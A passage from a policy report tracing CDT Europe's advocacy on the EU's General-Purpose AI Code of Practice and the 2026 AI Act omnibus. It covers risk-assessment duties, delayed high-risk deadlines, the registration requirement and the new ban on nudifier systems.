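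| Other risks | Select them if they are reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | List possible risks, including those to fundamental rights; analyse them; identify any that are systemic |
| Risk tiers | Mandatory only for the four | Also expected for other identified risks, unless tiers are unsuitable and the provider sets different criteria |
| External scrutiny before release | Risk assessments, including tests of the model, for identified risks | Tests of the model for identified risks |
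| Publication | Frameworks, and model reports or summaries of them, where necessary | Summaries of both, where necessary |

For CDT Europe, the second row is the main improvement. When compiling its list, a provider must now draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, CSAM and NCII. Company A could no longer ignore its dialect bias because it was not one of the four. It would have to consider discrimination, analyse the nature and sources of the risk, and describe to the AI Office how it reached its conclusion.

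A provider could still conclude that a model's bias is not a systemic risk. The final Code keeps "specific to high-impact capabilities" as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. Whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or with its reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. The Code therefore reflects CDT Europe's argument about scale, but scale alone can't make a risk systemic. CDT Europe had wanted fundamental rights risks on the mandatory list, but the final Code does not include them there.

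External scrutiny became somewhat narrower in the final Code. Outside assessors are now only expected to test the model, whereas in the third draft they were to carry out risk assessments that included such tests. Both versions exempt models that are about as safe as one already assessed. Both also let a provider go ahead if it has looked for qualified assessors without finding any, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. If a provider decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, no outside assessor has to test for it.

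The final Code also requires companies to publish less than the third draft did. They can publish a summary of their frameworks instead of the frameworks themselves with redactions, and they don't need to publish a summary of a model report if the model is similar to, or safer than, an earlier one. Researchers and affected groups may therefore never see the analysis of discrimination that is now required, which makes it less useful than it could be.

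The Act's negotiators had mixed reactions to the final Code. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But he and four other members also accused the Commission of allowing public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute and risk assessment rules to be weakened, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. Virkkunen said AI stakeholders had designed the Code together, which does not answer the complaint about who saw the final text first.

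Industry groups thought the chairs had asked for too much. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued on the day of publication, called the burden on providers disproportionate. Boniface de Champris acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler, but said that the Code still went beyond the Act and that some copyright provisions had got worse. The claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is hard to reconcile with its text on systemic risk, which leaves out checks that the Act's negotiators believed they had made mandatory. The claim is stronger on details such as the length of time the Code suggests for testing a model, which the Act does not specify.

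### Signatures and enforcement

By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed either.

The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties on GPAI providers began to apply. The Commission promised that for the first year, if signatories had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information.

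That year is over, and under the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026. This applies to Meta as well as to the signatories.

Given CDT Europe's concerns, the important question is how the AI Office treats a provider that considers the risk of discrimination and then rules it out. The office receives the provider's account of that decision and can contest it. It can also encourage changes to the Code. In the third draft, the chairs recommended a full review at least every two years, which would put the first in the summer of 2027.

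## Opposition to delaying and amending the AI Act, July 2025 to December 2026

On 9 July 2025, the day before the final Code came out, CDT Europe wrote to the Commission about a threat to the whole AI Act. Earlier that month, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, had asked for a "two-year clock-stop", as Kroet reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025). The companies wanted to pause the duties for high-risk systems and GPAI models. The Commission was also planning to simplify the EU's digital rules through an "omnibus", a law that amends several others at once.

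CDT Europe drafted its letter with the consumer organisation BEUC, the digital rights network EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed the letter, which 5Rights Foundation published as *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They opposed any delay or reopening and saw no credible evidence that either was necessary. The Commission had presented its first omnibus, on corporate sustainability, as simplification, but the signatories thought it greatly weakened the laws it amended. They argued that even "targeted changes" to the AI Act could therefore go much further than planned.

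### From the September letter to the November statement

In September CDT Europe turned to national enforcement. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and almost none had done so. On 22 September CDT Europe and the Open Government Partnership brought together about 50 people from civil society, EU institutions, governments and regulators to discuss implementation. The next day CDT Europe and 30 other groups published EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), asking governments to pass the necessary laws that year and the Commission to press those that did not. They accused the Commission of encouraging the delays by preparing to postpone parts of the Act.

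Some businesses also opposed a pause. In a version of the letter posted by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, the signatories cited *Let the Clock Run*, a statement by the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. Those companies stood to gain from the Act's conformity assessments, but they had also prepared for the original dates.

CDT Europe responded in its own name to the Commission's consultation on the omnibus. In a summary of the response on 6 November, it argued that lawmakers should leave the Act intact and put it into practice soon, because Europe relied on it to protect human rights from AI and it "already strikes the right balance". This was generous to a law that CDT Europe had wanted to base on rights rather than levels of risk. The next day, its staff led a session at Mozilla's festival on the Act's limited remedies for people harmed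 by AI. The change of tone made sense tactically, since the likely alternative to the existing Act was a weaker one, but CDT Europe will find it harder to ask for improvements later after calling the Act balanced.

A week later CDT Europe and 126 other organisations signed Amnesty International's harsher *Joint statement*, which described the omnibus as an attempt to "covertly dismantle" Europe's protections. In its own post about the statement, CDT Europe warned that the plans "risk gutting protections" in the AI Act and could lead to wider deregulation, including of data protection law, but it did not call them covert. The Commission later put most of its changes to data law in a separate proposal, which was still under negotiation in autumn 2026.

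### The case for changing the Act

The Commission published its AI Omnibus proposal on 19 November 2025. Its strongest argument was that the EU had not given companies what they needed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to Marcelin (2026) in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a note from the European Parliament's research service. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but by May it had only a draft. According to a European Parliament briefing (2026), consultations had revealed further gaps, including delays in naming national authorities and the bodies that check whether systems meet the Act's requirements.

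Company B, which sells the hiring tool, would have had to show by August 2026 that its data checks, accuracy and human oversight were adequate, with no standard defining how much was enough and, in many countries, no authority to ask. The Act lets companies comply without a standard, but B might have paid for a compliance process that a later standard made obsolete. That expense is harder for a small company to afford than for a large one. The German AI association KIBV (2026) described a small legal-technology firm that faced about a thousand pages of regulatory material.

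Some critics thought the Commission was too timid. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE called the delay a "necessary pause" in *AI omnibus* (2026) and wanted lawmakers to use it for deeper reform. If the duties themselves are too heavy or overlap with other laws, a later date only postpones the problem. The ECR Group, a right-wing group in the European Parliament, later judged the final deal "too cautious" and complained that it gave companies little relief.

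CDT Europe and its co-signatories had already responded in July to the argument that standards were late. They called it "especially regrettable" that industry was using the delay to ask for a pause, because they held industry mainly responsible for it. Companies supply much of the expertise on standards committees, and the signatories cited research by Corporate Europe Observatory on their influence there. But influence over a standard's content doesn't prove that companies delayed it, and the letter contains no direct evidence that they did. B may never have had a seat on a committee. Governments had also missed deadlines, as CDT Europe and its co-signatories complained in September.

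CDT Europe's criticism of how the Commission had prepared the proposal was better supported. CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bars and law societies, cited CDT Europe's December 2025 brief, *Digital Omnibus Threatens Hard-Won AI Safeguards*, on the lack of impact assessments and the unrepresentative stakeholder meetings. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares (2026), for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that one consultation meeting had 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society. An impact assessment could have compared what companies would save with what people would lose, which was the main question in dispute.

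### Later dates for high-risk systems

Faegre Drinker's *The European Union's Digital Omnibus and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only after it had decided that standards, support tools and guidance were available. Annex III systems would then have six months to comply, and AI in regulated products would have twelve. If the Commission made no such decision, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for products.

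So if the Commission had found everything ready on 1 March 2027, B's duties would have begun on 1 September. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when B's duties began, because the latest allowed start date would have come before the one set by the decision.

Tying the duties to the standards addresses the complaint that companies lack guidance, but it makes planning difficult, since B could not have known its deadline until six months beforehand. Anyone able to delay the standards could also have delayed the law, at least until the latest date. techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026) reported in February that the member states' first draft removed the Commission's trigger and kept the two latest dates as fixed ones. This probably delayed the duties very little, because an early start already looked unlikely. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the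 standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

CDT Europe opposed any postponement. A delay would leave people without the Act's protection for another 16 months for Annex III systems and another year for products. Data protection and equality law would still apply to a biased hiring tool, but under those laws a rejected applicant usually has to notice the problem and complain. The AI Act requires the provider to look for bias before selling the tool.

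Some of the damage could also outlast the delay. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system put on sale before 2 December 2027, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". The 2024 text already had this gap, but the delay extends it to products launched over another 16 months and gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may end sooner for AI software, because B will probably want to replace the language model under its tool within a few years. Whether that counts as a significant change in design could become an important legal question.

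### Registration of systems declared not high-risk

Suppose B also sells a program that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table. Under Article 6(3), B can decide for itself that this is only a narrow procedural task and the program is therefore not high-risk. If it does, B must document its reasoning and register the program in an EU database under Article 49(2).

The Commission proposed to drop the registration and keep the documentation, a change KIBV had campaigned for. An authority can only request B's reasoning if it knows the program exists, so registration has a purpose, even if it seems odd to make a company register a system because it is *not* high-risk. If B had wrongly exempted its ranking tool, which profiles applicants, the database would be one of the few places where an outsider could notice.

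CDT Europe defended the registration duty as part of a coalition. Sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to EU lawmakers in support of the duty, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, and epicenter.works' *Open letter A call to EU legislators* lists CDT Europe among the signatories. They called registration one of the Act's most important transparency safeguards. *Transparency isn't red tape, it's accountability*, a campaign message for the letter, said abolishing registration would save €100 per company. KIBV cites a Commission projection of up to €1 billion a year in administrative savings. If 10,000 companies each saved €100, the total would be €1 million, about a thousandth of the projected maximum.

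The coalition had support from institutions with less of a campaigning role. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against the change, and in a passage that CCBE quotes they wrote that the duty "does not seem unreasonable or disproportionate". CCBE was worried about courts and police. A program that sorts case files might look procedural but could still affect which evidence a prosecutor reads first. (Police systems go into a non-public part of the database, so registration helps supervisors there more than it helps the public.)

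A provider that ignores the Act altogether won't register, and a long list of harmless tools could make the doubtful ones hard to find. But at €100 per company, registration would be worthwhile even if it caught only a few mistakes.

### The ban on "nudifier" systems

A nudifier is an AI system that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual one. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of such images of women, and some of children. Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. That chapter does not require signatories to treat non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as a systemic risk, although CDT Europe had asked for this requirement in 2024.

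The Commission's proposal had no ban on nudifiers. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations because EU law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that the omnibus was seen as a chance to close this gap.

The ban has three parts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Companies may not market a system whose purpose is to create non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against creating them. People and organisations may not use a system to create them. The safety requirement matters most for general chatbots like Grok, which have many legitimate uses.

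CDT Europe's Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier welcomed the ban as an important step but criticised the drafts on two points, as Soares reported in April. The first was that the drafts required providers to have "effective" safeguards but hardly explained what that meant. The agreed text gives more guidance, listing measures such as cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse, according to Soares's *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (2026). It doesn't settle how often a safeguard may fail before regulators consider it inadequate.

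CDT Europe's second concern was how companies would verify consent. The ban covers only images made without consent, so a company that allows sexual images of real people has to find out whether the person depicted agreed. To check, it might ask for identity documents or a face scan and store them with a record of the images. A leak would then expose the people the law is meant to protect. The check could also fail, for example if an abusive partner forces someone to agree.

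The final text requires "reliable mechanisms" for collecting and proving consent and makes them subject to the GDPR. This reduces the danger, but most of CDT Europe's objection still applies. A ban on all sexual images of real people would make the checks unnecessary, but it would also stop consenting adults from making such images. Most large providers will probably refuse these requests altogether, in which case the privacy risk will fall mainly on customers of specialised services.

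### The negotiations and the final text

Talks between Parliament and the Council broke down on 28 April 2026 after about twelve hours, as techUK reported. The main obstacle was how to treat products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, machinery and medical devices, rather than any of the three matters above. Parliament wanted to take these products out of the AI Act's direct scope and write the Act's requirements into the product laws instead. CDT Europe and 32 other organisations had asked lawmakers to leave the Act's scope alone, according to iubenda's *AI Omnibus deal looks close, with one open question*. Caroli warned that if a chatbot in a doll told a child to do something harmful, nobody could hold the manufacturer to account until lawmakers had updated the toy rules.

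CDT Europe and its allies had predicted this kind of expansion in July 2025. But reopening the Act also made the nudifier ban possible, so it could strengthen protections as well as weaken them.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Of the disputed products, only machinery moved to its own rules, and the Greens credited themselves and others with stopping further exemptions for German industry in Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*. The Council followed on 29 June, and the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was in force by early August. On the main points it compares with the earlier texts as follows:

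| | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards and guidance are ready, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards and guidance are ready, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of Annex III systems declared not high-risk | Required | Abolished | Required, with simpler entries |
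| Nudifier systems | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also changed the rules on AI literacy, the use of sensitive data to correct bias and the labelling of AI-generated content.

The law-firm briefing *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council both wanted to keep registration. The shorter entries are a reasonable compromise if an outsider can still see why a provider claims the exemption. Otherwise, the database will show outsiders that a system exists but give them little reason to question it.

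The nudifier ban will be harder to enforce than it was to agree on. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but it will deter few companies in countries where no authority can impose it. In June 2026 only eight member states had named a market surveillance authority, and even those had limited powers until national laws were in place. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that it could act under the GDPR but not yet under the AI Act. CDT Europe and its co-signatories had complained about the missing authorities nine months earlier.

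### CDT Europe after the deal

CDT Europe's reaction to the deal was restrained. According to a summary of its May 2026 AI Bulletin, CDT Europe (2026) called May "a defining month for EU AI governance" and reported the agreement alongside the Commission's new draft guidance on high-risk systems and transparency. Its allies were more critical. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the rejection of some of the most dangerous changes but said the law still rolled back fundamental rights protections. In June, nine organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, issued a joint position, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which described the law as a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". CDT Europe was not among the nine, but it may still have agreed with them, as it had opposed delay in every letter it signed in 2025.

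In its June bulletin, CDT Europe wrote that the Commission had set up the Act's oversight bodies "after significant delays". One was the Advisory Forum, through which companies, civil society and others advise the Commission and the AI Board. CDT Europe and its co-signatories had complained in July 2025 that the forum did not yet exist. It first met on 19 June 2026.

On 16 November the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. For two years she will represent the forum's non-commercial members, while Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata will represent the commercial ones. The forum can only advise, but it gives CDT Europe a formal channel to the Commission that the organisation lacked when the Code was being drafted.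 The AI Office has suggested that the forum could advise on AI companions and AI agents.

The Commission is also preparing the template that public bodies and some companies must use to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). CDT Europe had supported such assessments while the EU was negotiating the Act. Because of the omnibus, a city council that uses B's hiring tool will not have to do one until December 2027. Comments on the draft template are open until 15 January 2027.
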